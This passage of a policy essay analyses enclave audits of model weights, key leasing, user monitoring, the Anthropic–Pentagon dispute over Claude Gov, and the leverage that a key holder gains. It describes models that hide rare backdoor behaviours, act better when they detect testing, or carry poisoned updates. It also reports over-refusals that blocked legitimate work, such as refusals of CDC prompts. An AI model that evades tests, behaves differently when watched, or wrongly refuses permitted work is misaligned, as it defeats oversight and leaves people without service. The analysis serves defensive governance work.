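2. The developer sends it the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends it an encrypted test program and questions. Neither can read what the other sends.
3. The enclave runs the tests in an isolated compartment and outputs only an overall score.
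4. It signs a statement that ties the score to hashes of the weights, the program and the questions, and publishes the statement in a public log.

When the model goes into service, another enclave checks the weights against the log before it accepts requests. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links it to the audited weights. A hospital in B would therefore know that the developer had delivered the same model it submitted for testing.

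Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with AWS's Nitro enclaves and ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks on a Llama model with 8 billion weights. These enclaves could not use a GPU, so the model ran on CPUs with its weights compressed to four bits each. The GPU used for comparison ran the 16-bit version.

| | Enclave | Processor without enclave | GPU without enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
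| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Knowledge questions answered correctly | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave slowed the model by only a tenth, and the rest of the gap comes from the lack of a GPU. The enclave cost 48 times as much as the GPU, based on Schnabl and colleagues' own prices. They give the extra cost as 21.7 times, but that is the ratio for the processor without an enclave.

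Trask and colleagues later used an H100 enclave to test a proprietary model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, supplied safety prompts that no model had processed before, and Singapore's AI safety institute ran its own secret set. The enclave hid Google's weights from the evaluators and their prompts from Google, so Google could not train the model on the prompts.

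The trial still relied heavily on trust in Google. Rewriting all of the model's code to use only approved functions would have taken too much engineering work, so AVERI accepted some code that it could not inspect. Outsiders could not reproduce the operating system's builds exactly. Google supplied the model and the cloud, and its own services signed and verified the attestation, which was part of the evidence. A ministry in B that suspected the developer would want an independent party to verify the attestation.

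A pass shows that particular weights got a particular score on particular questions. Suppose a hidden behaviour appears once in 100,000 ordinary requests. The chance of seeing it at least once among 500 test prompts is

1 − 0.99999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.5%

If users in B sent 10,000 requests a day, they would encounter it about once every ten days. A model might also detect that it was being tested and behave better than it would in normal use. The overall score can hide one very harmful answer among hundreds of harmless ones. If the auditor tested a compressed version, the log proves that this version came from the full model, but not that the two behave alike.

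Besides questioning the model, an auditor could run a backdoor scanner inside the enclave, where the weights are readable. This would give B some of the white-box evidence it otherwise lacks, although there seems to be no public example of this with a sealed commercial model. The developer might object to a scanner like Microsoft's, which extracts pieces of the training data, unless the enclave released only a short list of suspected triggers.

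### Published software logs

Users also need to know that they are getting the same software as everyone else. For each version of Private Cloud Compute, Apple publishes the software and records its measurement in a public log from which it cannot secretly remove entries. An iPhone encrypts its request so that only servers with a listed measurement can read it. If Apple made a special version to spy on one customer, it would have to list that version publicly, or the customer's phone would not use it.

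Logs of this kind usually include a hash that depends on all earlier entries. Anyone who has saved an old hash can detect whether the company has rewritten the log. Outside researchers can also study the published software.

The developer in A could list the hash of the weights along with the measurement of the software. A hospital in B could then confirm that it was using the same model as customers in A. This would rule out a special model for B, but the shared model could still have a loyalty triggered by B's language or the names of its ministers.

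### Who may monitor the users

Apple designed Private Cloud Compute so that its own staff cannot read users' requests and the servers keep nothing after answering. The developer in A could promise the same to patients in B, but it would then struggle to enforce its limits on use. If a customer splits a forbidden task across many requests, only someone who can compare those requests can detect it. Schnabl and colleagues give each session a fresh enclave with empty memory, which protects users but also erases the history needed for that comparison. Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests affects users' privacy much more directly than monitoring a training run does, and that the law on it is underdeveloped.

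| What the software reports to A | What the developer can detect | What users in B give up |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing; the filter can still block single requests | Nothing |
| Numbers of requests and tokens | Unusual volume, perhaps a sign of distillation | How much they use the model, and when |
| Requests that the filter flags | Recognisable forbidden tasks | Privacy of flagged requests, including false alarms |
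| All requests and answers | Many divided tasks and distillation attempts | All confidentiality towards the developer |

One compromise would be to keep the history in B, encrypted so that only the enclave can read it. A measured program could search several weeks of requests for forbidden patterns and send the developer only an alert. To read the requests behind an alert, the developer would need the consent of a court or regulator in B, which could hold part of the key. Users would have to accept the program's definition of a forbidden pattern. As with a stored lease record, the enclave would have to detect whether the operator had restored an older copy of the history.

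This might work for a hospital, whose managers could face a regulator if they broke the rules. It would be weaker if the customer were the government of B, which might control the regulator. Ansari finds that none of the 20 mechanisms is adequate against a highly capable state that deploys the model itself. The developer would learn from an alert that the government had broken the agreement, and could then refuse to renew the lease.

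## A deployed model its developer could not reach: Claude on Pentagon networks

A developer that no longer trusts a government customer can refuse to renew its lease, but Anthropic had no lease to withhold when it fell out with the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) in early 2026 over how the military could use Claude. Two lawsuits then produced an unusually detailed account of who controls a model after its developer has delivered it. Neither lawsuit tested encrypted weights, attestation or key release, so the dispute shows what a developer can control without them.

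### Where Claude ran and who could reach it

Much of this account comes from the undisputed facts in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon also used Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic's role ended when it handed a model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors. After that, the company could not open, alter or shut down the model, or see what users asked it. In April 2026 Anthropic told a federal appeals court in Washington, in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), that it had "no back door or remote kill switch".

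The brief places the models in a "government-secure enclave". This appears to mean a closed government network, not a protected area inside a processor.

A deployed Claude model stays the same until someone replaces it. Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software and has to train a new model. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers test the new model on prompts that resemble real tasks, and compare its answers with a baseline and with people's answers. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. Each update is a separate delivery that the customer can turn down.

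The government disputed part of this in the Washington case. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, listed ways the company could still affect its models after delivery. Anthropic replied that its security-cleared engineers could reach a deployed model only with the Pentagon's permission and under its supervision. In the San Francisco case, the government offered no evidence against the company's account.

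The six powers that make up control of a model were divided as follows:

| Power | Who had it after delivery |
|---|---|
| Run | The Pentagon and its contractors |
| Stop | The Pentagon and its contractors, but not Anthropic |
| Copy | Not stated |
| Change | Anthropic, but only by supplying a new model that the Pentagon approved; whether the Pentagon could retrain a model is not stated |
| Observe | The Pentagon, but not Anthropic |
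| Direct | The Pentagon, within the limits of the model's training and the contract |

Neither Judge Lin nor Anthropic names the cloud providers that hosted Claude Gov or says whether those providers, the contractors or the Pentagon could read the weights. This is the largest gap in the public account, because with readable weights the Pentagon could have removed the model's refusals or run the model elsewhere.

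### Refusals that need no connection

Anthropic protects its commercial models in three ways. It trains them to behave as it intends, runs separate safeguards that monitor requests and sometimes intervene, and makes customers agree to a usage policy. Judge Lin found that only some of this carried over to Claude Gov. Claude Gov's monitoring software gave each prompt a risk score but could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores. The usage policy always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it. Training was therefore the only one of the three protections that could still affect an answer on the Pentagon's networks.

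Training adjusts a model's weights so that, after certain requests, the tokens that begin a refusal get the highest scores. Every copy of the weights has this tendency. It needs no key, clock or message from the developer, so it remains even if the operator disconnects the servers from every outside network. But the developer can't adjust it remotely. If the model refuses something it should allow, the customer has to work around the problem or wait for a new version.

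For example, Anthropic says in its brief that commercial versions of Claude may refuse to work with classified documents, so the company trained Claude Gov to handle them better. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude also refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public-health agency, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this. This second example is less clear because Judge Lin does not specify whether the refusals came from the model's training or from the separate safeguards.

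Neither court document shows that Anthropic trained Claude Gov to refuse the two prohibited uses. Judge Lin describes the policy as a purely contractual limit. If an officer had used Claude for mass surveillance, the model might have refused or complied, and Anthropic would not have known.

### The ultimatum

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began negotiating over putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill soldiers or civilians. It also argued that existing law did not account for what AI could do with large amounts of information about Americans.

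On 24 February 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which lets the government exclude a supplier from military contracts, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Judge Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential.

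Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation, dated 3 March, relied on two statutes.

The Pentagon nevertheless allowed itself up to six months to stop using Claude, and Hegseth ordered Anthropic to keep providing its services in the meantime. Anthropic could not have withdrawn the models on Pentagon networks anyway, whereas it cut off customers worldwide when it disabled two commercial models in June.

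### From a remote switch to a poisoned update

Michael set out the government's reasons in a four-page memorandum. He argued that Anthropic's restrictions would give the company an "operational veto", and that it could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also warned that the model was a black box that might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

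Michael later explained part of the veto claim. He said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had suggested that the Pentagon could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its restrictions. Anthropic denies that it ever wanted an approval role and says it offered contract language ruling one out. Even if Michael's account is right, such a rule would have differed from a key holder's veto, because the model would have kept running even if an officer broke the contract by not calling.

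The government dropped its claim about a remote switch. On 17 March Michael told the San Francisco court that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from updates. In later filings the government's lawyers called the threat "model poisoning" and wrote that Anthropic's real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern".

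To shut off a running model, a developer needs a working connection or an expiring permission, and Anthropic had neither. A developer without either could still poison the next version during training, if the customer then accepted it. The government conceded that this risk was no greater with Anthropic's technology than with any other black-box model, and gave no evidence that the company had tampered with a model.

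Judge Lin noted that, on the evidence before her, the government had not shown that its tests would miss such tampering. Tests that rely on prompts can still miss a great deal, as the auditors did in Lamerton and Roger's study of secret loyalties. The Pentagon's worry about future versions was therefore reasonable, but it applied to every supplier whose models the Pentagon could test only with prompts.

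### Two statutes and two rulings

Anthropic had to sue twice because challenges under one of the statutes go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington.

| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Court | District court, Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit, three judges |
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Risk it covers | An adversary sabotaging or subverting a national-security system | Sabotage or manipulation of technology that the government buys, such as software |
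| Supplier's right to reply first | None in the statute | 30 days, except in urgent cases |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the government, 2–1 |

Judge Lin held that § 3252 is aimed at covert acts such as planting malicious code. A supplier that openly insists on its contract terms does not fit that description. She found that Hegseth had not properly considered milder measures, which the statute requires him to do, and that under the Pentagon's own rules the wrong official had assessed the risk. She also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements and had denied it a fair chance to respond. Her ruling covered the wider bans as well but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

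The D.C. Circuit had been more cautious, declining in April to suspend the § 4713 designation because it did not want to manage how the military obtained AI during an active conflict. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, reports that Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in September. He concluded that Hegseth had stayed within the limits of the statute and the Constitution, because weighing the risks of new technology was part of the secretary's job. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority also rejected the retaliation claim. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk, according to the Clearinghouse.

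Katsas wrote of the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. A model could halt an operation by refusing one of the steps, without anyone using a remote switch, so this danger is compatible with Judge Lin's finding that Anthropic could not reach its deployed models.

Even rare refusals could matter in a long task. Suppose a model wrongly refuses one permitted step in 1,000, and an operation has 200 steps. If each refusal is independent of the others, the chance of at least one is

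1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

The Pentagon could detect a problem of this size before deployment. A test with 5,000 realistic prompts would produce about five refusals on average, with a better than 99% chance of at least one. The Pentagon could then reject the version, ask for a new one or keep a second model ready. It would be much less likely to find a refusal that a developer had deliberately tied to a rare trigger.

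On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The government had appealed against a temporary order that Judge Lin issued in March, but both sides had agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Congress might also change the law. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), an observer's account of a July hearing, mentions a defence bill that would prohibit designating an American company as a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms.

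### The next version

Anthropic could not control a model after delivering it, but it could still decide how to train the next version and whether to supply it. A customer that keeps an old model may still want the new one. In April 2026, Anthropic announced a new model, Mythos, and gave selected users access for defensive cybersecurity work. Judge Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying Mythos around that time, while the Pentagon was still defending its designation of Anthropic in court.

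But the Pentagon could also do without the next version of Claude. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers and that none of them would ever have a veto over the military. Gulf News' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* reports that after the break the Pentagon cancelled a contract worth up to $200 million and OpenAI agreed to supply its technology instead. The Pentagon could run the old model while it looked for a replacement, and the designation let it keep Anthropic's models out of its contractors' military work as well as its own.

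A lease would have given Anthropic the power to stop Claude, although someone would have had to carry each renewal into the closed networks. It would also have made the Pentagon's original accusation true, because the company could have let the model expire during an operation. The Pentagon regarded two contract clauses as a veto, so it would probably not accept an actual means of stopping the model unless it had no good alternative.

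## How much political leverage a key confers

A lease would have let Anthropic stop Claude on the Pentagon's networks, but the Pentagon could also have stopped it by switching off the servers. Similarly, the model runs only while the developer in A supplies a key and the operator in B supplies electricity, so either can end the service.

The operator can shut the model down at any moment by cutting the power, whereas the developer can do so by withholding the key only when the lease runs out or the machine restarts. Either action causes the same outage, which hurts both sides. Threatening an outage gives one side leverage only if the other would rather make a concession than endure it.

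### An upper limit on the key holder's threat

Suppose the developer, or the government behind it, tells B to change a policy or lose the model. If B refuses, it goes without the model until it has a substitute or has extracted the weights. After that the key no longer matters. B therefore has no financial reason to concede more than it would lose in the meantime:

value of the threat ≤ d × min(s, e)

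where d is B's loss per day, s the number of days until B has a substitute and e the number of days until it has extracted the weights.

Suppose hospitals, ministries and firms in B would lose $2 million a day without the model. Buying and installing an equally good replacement would take 90 days, and extraction would take 200, so the threat is worth at most $180 million. Now suppose someone publishes an open-weight model (one that anybody can download) that is a few months behind the developer's. B can have it running in five days, and it replaces 85% of the value. B then loses $2 million a day for five days and $0.3 million a day for the other 85, or $35.5 million in total.

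| Situation in B | Calculation (in $ million) | Most the threat is worth |
|---|---|---|
| No substitute for 90 days | 2 × 90 | $180 million |
| Extraction possible in 10 days | 2 × 10 | $20 million |
| Open-weight model in service after 5 days | 2 × 5 + 0.3 × 85 | $35.5 million |
| Open-weight model already installed | 0.3 × 90 | $27 million |
| Operator already has a secret copy | 2 × 0 | Nothing |

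The open-weight model removes four-fifths of the developer's leverage, even though the developer's own model is better and B would still prefer it. B can get most of this protection cheaply by keeping an open-weight model on its disks and practising the switch. In the last row, the developer might not know that its threat was empty.

A long lease weakens the threat further because B can prepare while the model is still running. If the developer announces the day after renewing a 30-day lease that it won't renew again, B has about a month to install the replacement, and the $180 million falls to about $120 million. The lease also limits how long the operator has to extract the weights. After it expires, forged attestation would help him only if he could pose as an approved site elsewhere. An operator who needs ten days to extract the weights would succeed under a 30-day lease and probably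 fail under a 24-hour one.

The formula leaves out harms that nobody can sensibly price, such as a patient's death during an outage. It also assumes that B will choose the smaller loss. A government may accept a larger loss than conceding would bring if it fears further demands or cannot be seen to give in to a foreign company.

Carrying out the threat also costs the developer money. Suppose it earns $0.5 million a day in B and the same in each of 19 other countries. Losing B's business for ninety days would cost it $45 million. If five of the other countries became worried and left for a year, it would lose about $913 million more. B therefore knows that a developer with many foreign customers has good reason to use its veto rarely.

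The leverage from any one model also declines over time. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, which reports that the cost of running a system at the level of GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. A capability that only one company can supply this year may be cheap and widely available two years later. The developer can keep its leverage only by continuing to supply models clearly better than the free ones.

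### The custodian's threat

The same reasoning limits the operator's threat to switch the servers off. The developer loses $0.5 million a day until it can serve the same customers from somewhere else. If moving them to a data centre in a neighbouring country takes 60 days, the threat is worth at most $30 million. If a law in B forbids their data from leaving the country, the developer cannot move them and loses the income for the rest of the contract, which would be $365 million with two years left.

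The outage also hurts B's own users. If B has no open-weight model in reserve, each day costs B $2 million and the developer $0.5 million, so B has more reason to end the dispute. If B already has one installed, it loses only $0.3 million a day, and the developer has more reason to end the dispute. An event that neither side controls, such as a third company publishing its weights, can therefore quickly change which side has more leverage.

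Suppose the developer paid for 4,000 GPUs in B at $30,000 each. If B's government seizes them, the developer loses $120 million of hardware as well as its income. The government can't use the weights without the developer's key, but it can still load an open-weight model onto the same GPUs. The GPUs therefore remain worth seizing unless the chips themselves need a licence to run.

The operator can also threaten to attack the enclave. While relations are good, he stands to lose future income if the developer catches him. If the developer refuses to renew the lease, he loses that income anyway, so he has one less major reason to leave the hardware alone. A refusal, or even a warning of one, may therefore provoke the theft that the key was meant to prevent. This risk is most serious for the developer if the model has dangerous capabilities, because money could not make up for the loss.

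### Locked weapons in allied countries

Governments faced a similar division between holding a weapon and holding its code during the Cold War, when the United States stationed nuclear weapons with allied forces in Europe. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, recounts that President Kennedy stopped sending more of these weapons until officials were planning to fit them with permissive action links. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *The Soviet Nuclear Weapon Legacy* describes these links as switches that allow a weapon to be armed only after someone enters a code. American officials wanted them partly to prevent "an Ally Seizing a Weapon". The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) records Kennedy's decision to buy such devices for all the nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether American or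 allied forces held the weapons.

The host countries also wanted a veto. Italy asked for "control in the use" of any nuclear weapon on its territory. The locks did not give Italy a veto, because the codes only prevented the weapons from being used without American consent.

The locks seem to have done more to make the deployments acceptable than to coerce anyone. Kennedy was unwilling to put more weapons in other countries' hands without locks. Encrypted weights could similarly make a developer willing to let its best models run abroad instead of keeping them at home, and more governments would then depend on a key.

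The comparison fails because a locked nuclear weapon is still useful to its host, whereas a locked model does no work. The weapon is supposed to stay unused, and it deters an enemy as long as the enemy believes that the code would arrive in a war. Italy therefore lost nothing on an ordinary day by not having the code. In the formula, d was close to zero for a NATO ally in peacetime, but a hospital in B would feel the loss of its model within minutes.

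### The missiles in Ukraine

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, its nuclear weapons and their launch codes ended up with different governments that distrusted each other. Ukraine had the third-largest nuclear arsenal in the world, according to Budjeryn (2022), in *Non-Proliferation and State Succession*. Its territory held 176 intercontinental missiles with 1,240 warheads, 44 long-range bombers and about 2,600 smaller weapons. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, and the commander of the former Soviet republics' joint forces in Moscow held the authority to launch.

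Launch crews in Ukraine could not fire the missiles without codes from above, and SIPRI reports that the system locked them out after three wrong attempts. Moscow could also bypass the crews and fire land-based missiles directly. *Interpreting the Bomb* (Sinovets and Budjeryn, 2017) describes an agreement that the leaders of the four republics with nuclear weapons would decide on any launch together, over a special telephone line. Yeltsin allegedly then issued a secret decree that let him act alone in an emergency. The paper's evidence for the decree is a remark by Kazakhstan's president to a French minister, so its existence is uncertain, but no device would have stopped Yeltsin from launching without consulting the other leaders.

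Ukraine wanted such a device, a "blocking button", but at a meeting in April 1992 the head of a Ukrainian company that designed missile guidance systems said that engineers could not add one without Russia's agreement. Even without one, SIPRI points out, the republics could impede a launch by parking a truck on the roof of a silo. Yuri Kostenko, a Ukrainian minister, told the Los Angeles Times (1993) that Russia had the launch button but could not remove the weapons "without military force".

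People at the time and since have disagreed about how long Ukraine would have needed to gain control of the weapons for itself:

- Six months to a year to break the codes, according to senior Russian officers quoted by the American magazine Time. They were most worried about the cruise missiles and bombs for aircraft.
- Twelve to 18 months to gain full operational control, according to unnamed Western analysts cited in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s nukeless fate* (2023).
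- At least 10 to 15 years for Ukraine to produce its own missile for the existing silos, according to an assessment published by the National Security Archive.

The estimates differ so much mainly because they cover different tasks. Breaking a code is quicker than building a missile industry, and most of the existing industry was in Russia. The shorter estimates also come from interested parties. Russian officers had reason to alarm the West, and the article in Euromaidan Press argues that Ukraine gave up something it could have used.

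Technical details in SIPRI's study make the middle figure look optimistic. The 46 newer missiles could not hit targets closer than about 2,000 kilometres, which excluded much of European Russia. The 130 older ones could, but they ran on toxic, unstable liquid fuel, and Ukraine could not maintain them properly. Retargeting either type probably required satellite data Ukraine lacked. War on the Rocks, a defence publication, argues that Ukraine's engineers could have established direct control over parts of the arsenal. Ukraine could therefore plausibly have gained partial control within a year or two, but not a complete force of its own.

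Ukraine gained considerable leverage from possessing nuclear weapons, even without the codes. In early 1992 it suspended the transfer of the smaller weapons to Russia and resumed it only after Yeltsin had agreed to a procedure for verifying that Russia dismantled them. Washington had wanted its main arms-reduction treaty with Moscow to remain a two-party agreement, but had to admit Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan because they could refuse to let inspectors in. Under a deal with Russia and the US in January 1994, Ukraine received compensation worth about $1 billion for the uranium in its long-range warheads, mostly as fuel for its power stations, and it shipped the warheads only as fast as the fuel arrived.

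This leverage depended on still having the weapons. In 1993 Yeltsin was willing to discuss paying for the uranium in the long-range warheads, which were still in Ukraine, but not for the uranium in the smaller weapons, which had already left. Russia later reportedly cancelled some of Ukraine's energy debt in return for the smaller weapons. Kazakhstan's president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, who also badly wanted American investment, tried to use his country's missiles to get an American promise of defence, but Budjeryn reports that he received only the assurances given to every state without nuclear weapons. Ukraine's security assurances went little further on paper, and they did not prevent Russia from seizing Crimea in 2014.

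The formula helps explain why the codes gave Moscow so little power over Kyiv. Budjeryn finds that hardly anyone in Ukraine's leadership wanted the missiles as a lasting deterrent, so withholding the codes denied Ukraine little that it wanted. Ukraine had leverage because Russia and the United States urgently wanted the weapons moved.

### Why a warhead is a poor guide to weights

Ukraine could sell its possession of the warheads because a warhead is in only one place at a time, so Ukraine no longer had it once a train had carried it to Russia. The developer in A has the original of its model and does not need the encrypted files back, so holding them gives the operator in B nothing to sell. If the operator offered to delete them for a fee, the developer could not check that every copy was gone. The operator's leverage comes from the servers, the electricity and the customers in B.

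But if the protection fails, the developer in A loses more control than Moscow would have lost. Ukrainian engineers who broke one missile's lock would have had one missile, still in need of targeting, fuel and repairs, which would have been a grave but limited problem for Moscow. An operator who decrypts the weights once can run as many copies as he has chips for and give them to other countries, so the developer would lose its control over that model everywhere at once.

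Maintenance was a third source of leverage in Ukraine, separate from codes and possession. Time reported that Ukraine had stopped letting Russian engineers do routine maintenance on the missiles, and that Russian officers feared the missiles were deteriorating. Ukraine had a factory that serviced missiles in Russia, and the factory's chief designer proposed trading this service for Russian maintenance of the warheads. A stolen model needs no such service to keep working as it did at first, but an operator who wants corrections and new versions still depends on the developer.

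### Chip machines with a remote switch

A more recent case involves the Dutch company ASML, whose machines print the patterns on the most advanced computer chips, and its customer TSMC, which makes most of those chips in Taiwan. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that the two companies could disable the machines remotely if China invaded, and that ASML had assured the Dutch government of this. The story was widely repeated, including in the South China Morning Post's *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment*, but every version relies on Bloomberg's anonymous sources. Both companies declined to comment, according to insideHPC's *TSMC's ASML Chip Machines Can Be Remotely Shut Down* (2024). No outsider seems to know how the switch works or whether it would still work if an invader cut the network cables.

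If the report is accurate, the switch is aimed at someone who seizes the building by force, and ASML and TSMC would be on the same side. It could slightly discourage an invasion by making the factories worth less to the invader. Encrypted weights could do the same for an honest operator in B whose neighbour might seize the data centre. If the lease were short and no one renewed it, the invader would soon lose the use of the model and have only the chips.

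Evertiq's *ASML* doubts that the switch is necessary. Each machine costs over €200 million and needs a large team of specialists. They would probably leave during an invasion, and the machines would stop without them. A remote switch adds little when the machines already depend on their maker's staff. A model runs for months with little attention, so the developer in A relies much more on its key. Copying is another difference, as it is with warheads. An invader who decrypted a model's weights could copy them, but one who got an ASML machine working again would have only that machine and would still have to learn how to build another.

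### The governments behind the key

Even if the developer holds the keys, its government can order it to refuse or release them. The export-control directive that apparently led Anthropic to disable two models in June 2026 had the same effect as an order to refuse a key. If Hegseth had carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, the effect would have been the same as an order to release one.

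An order from the government of A makes the threat more believable, though it doesn't change the upper limit on B's loss. The developer might hesitate to lose $45 million of revenue in B and frighten its other customers, but a government pursuing a foreign-policy aim may not care much about one company's revenue.

Chipmakers have a less obvious power because key brokers trust their signatures. If a manufacturer revoked the certificates of the processors in B, any broker that checks for revocation would refuse them keys. The manufacturer's government could order the revocation even if neither the developer nor the operator wanted it.

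| Government of | What it could order | What would happen to the model in B |
|---|---|---|
| Country A | The developer to refuse the key | Stops when the lease ends |
| Country A | The developer to release the key to someone else | Another party gets usable access |
| The chipmaker's country | The chipmaker to revoke certificates | Stops at the next check, as would other developers' models on those chips |
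| The chipmaker's country | The chipmaker to certify a fake enclave | The weights could leak without the developer knowing |
| Country B | The operator to cut the power | Stops at once |
| Country B | The operator to open the machines | The weights may leak |

NVIDIA, Intel and AMD are all American companies. If a French developer placed its model in Brazil on their hardware, the United States would have a potential veto over a contract between two other countries. The developer could limit the damage from a fake certificate by releasing keys only to specific machines its own staff had installed. It could do much less about revocation, because a broker told to ignore revocations would also accept chips whose keys criminals had stolen.

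Revoking certificates as a political weapon would affect every service that used the same check, and customers everywhere would start to look for other suppliers. No government is publicly known to have ordered it, but a country that plans to depend on enclaves for decades has to consider that some future government might.

Dividing the key among holders in several countries would protect against such an order only if the holders also used enclaves from manufacturers in different countries.

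### European clouds and data centres in the Gulf

European customers of American cloud companies often have the reverse arrangement, in which the customer holds the key and the company holds the servers. If a government orders the company to hand over the customer's files, it gets only encrypted copies, unless the company's servers process the files outside an enclave.

A customer who holds the encryption key can still lose the service. Microsoft's "sovereign" cloud keeps customers' data in Europe, and only European nationals operate it. The research firm Forrester nevertheless concludes that customers risk the US government "pulling the kill switch", according to Computer Weekly's *Considerations for ensuring a minimum viable digital sovereign cloud*. European staff may be slower to carry out such an order, but they work for an American company that depends on American software.

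A customer's key protects the customer but gives it hardly any leverage. If one European ministry withheld its key, Microsoft would lose that ministry's fees, while the ministry would lose access to its own working files. If Microsoft withdrew its service, the ministry might be unable to work. The back-up code that Microsoft promised to store in Switzerland would shorten the outage, which reduces s in the formula, as an open-weight model does for the hospital in B.

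Gulf countries are trying to become custodians for other countries. Jasim Rahman, chief information officer of the Qatari company Power International Holding, told Computer Weekly about plans for "digital embassies", in which other countries would keep critical data and systems on GPU servers in Qatar in case of war or natural disaster. He gave Rwanda as an example. Estonia already has a data embassy in Luxembourg. Switching off a back-up site would barely affect its owner on a normal day, but during an emergency the owner could lose everything it had stored there. The host therefore has the most leverage during an emergency, when the owner is weakest. Even if Rwanda held every key, it would need a second site in another country to protect itself against a shutdown.

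Rahman also says his company is taking a "balanced approach", with western and eastern groups of servers, because few countries produce the chips. This makes sense as protection against the certificate problem. If one chipmaker's government withdrew its support, the other group could keep working, provided the models ran on both types of chip.

Other Gulf projects give American companies a larger role. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and the US Commerce Department said American companies would operate its data centres. The AI developer, the operator and the chipmaker would then all be American companies that answer to the US government. The Emirates would still control the land, the electricity and the police, so they could switch the servers off or seize them. But they would have little opportunity to tamper with the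 servers unnoticed while American staff were there.

OpenAI's published terms for partner states do not specify whether a running model would stop after a refusal, or how soon. A host country can judge its exposure only if the contract states the length of the lease, the location of the key broker and who may order a refusal.

### Whether keys concentrate power

Supporters of encrypted weights can argue that keys limit the power of whoever controls the buildings. A general who seized the data centres in B in a coup would get a very capable model if its weights were readable. If the key were in A, he could use the model for at most the rest of the lease. Keys could also limit the power of the country with the most servers, which is the purpose of the shared key in Forethought's plan.

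Critics can answer that keys let one company or state command infrastructure that other people paid for. If data centres in 50 countries all ran one developer's model, that developer could cut off the hospitals, ministries and banks that relied on it, and could change the model's behaviour in its next version. The hosts would provide the land and electricity, but their only control over what the machines did would be to turn them off.

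Gomes provides evidence for part of this concern. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15%. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of these offer GPUs. Gomes argues that restricting access to weights deepens other countries' dependence on a few providers and governments, whereas open weights give them some capacity of their own. Gomes concedes that open weights also let people remove a model's safeguards, and wants to distribute weights widely and have the chips enforce the rules, under an international body similar to the one that inspects nuclear facilities. This would end the developers' control over the models, but whoever wrote the rules for the chips would gain a very similar power.

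Which side is right depends partly on whether the danger comes from a single copy or from scale. Suppose ten countries each have one data centre of equal size. Each data centre has a 2% chance per year of falling into the wrong hands, a single key holder in A has a 5% chance, and these events are independent.

With readable weights at every site, the chance that somebody captures at least one copy is

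1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

If the weights are encrypted under a single key, someone who captures a site gets no usable copy of the model as long as the enclave stays secure, so the main risk is the 5% chance of losing the key holder. The key is clearly the safer choice if one copy in the wrong hands is enough for a disaster, for example because the model can help design a biological weapon.

The answer changes when we count how much computing power each capture yields. Whoever captures one site has a tenth of the computing power, so with readable weights and a 2% chance of capture at each of the ten sites, the expected share under hostile control is 10 × 2% × 10%, or 2%. Whoever captures the key holder could influence all ten sites, so a 5% chance of that gives an expected share of 5%. If the main fear is that someone will command most of the world's AI at once, a single key increases the risk. Dividing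 the key among several countries would reduce this risk while keeping most of the protection against a stolen copy.

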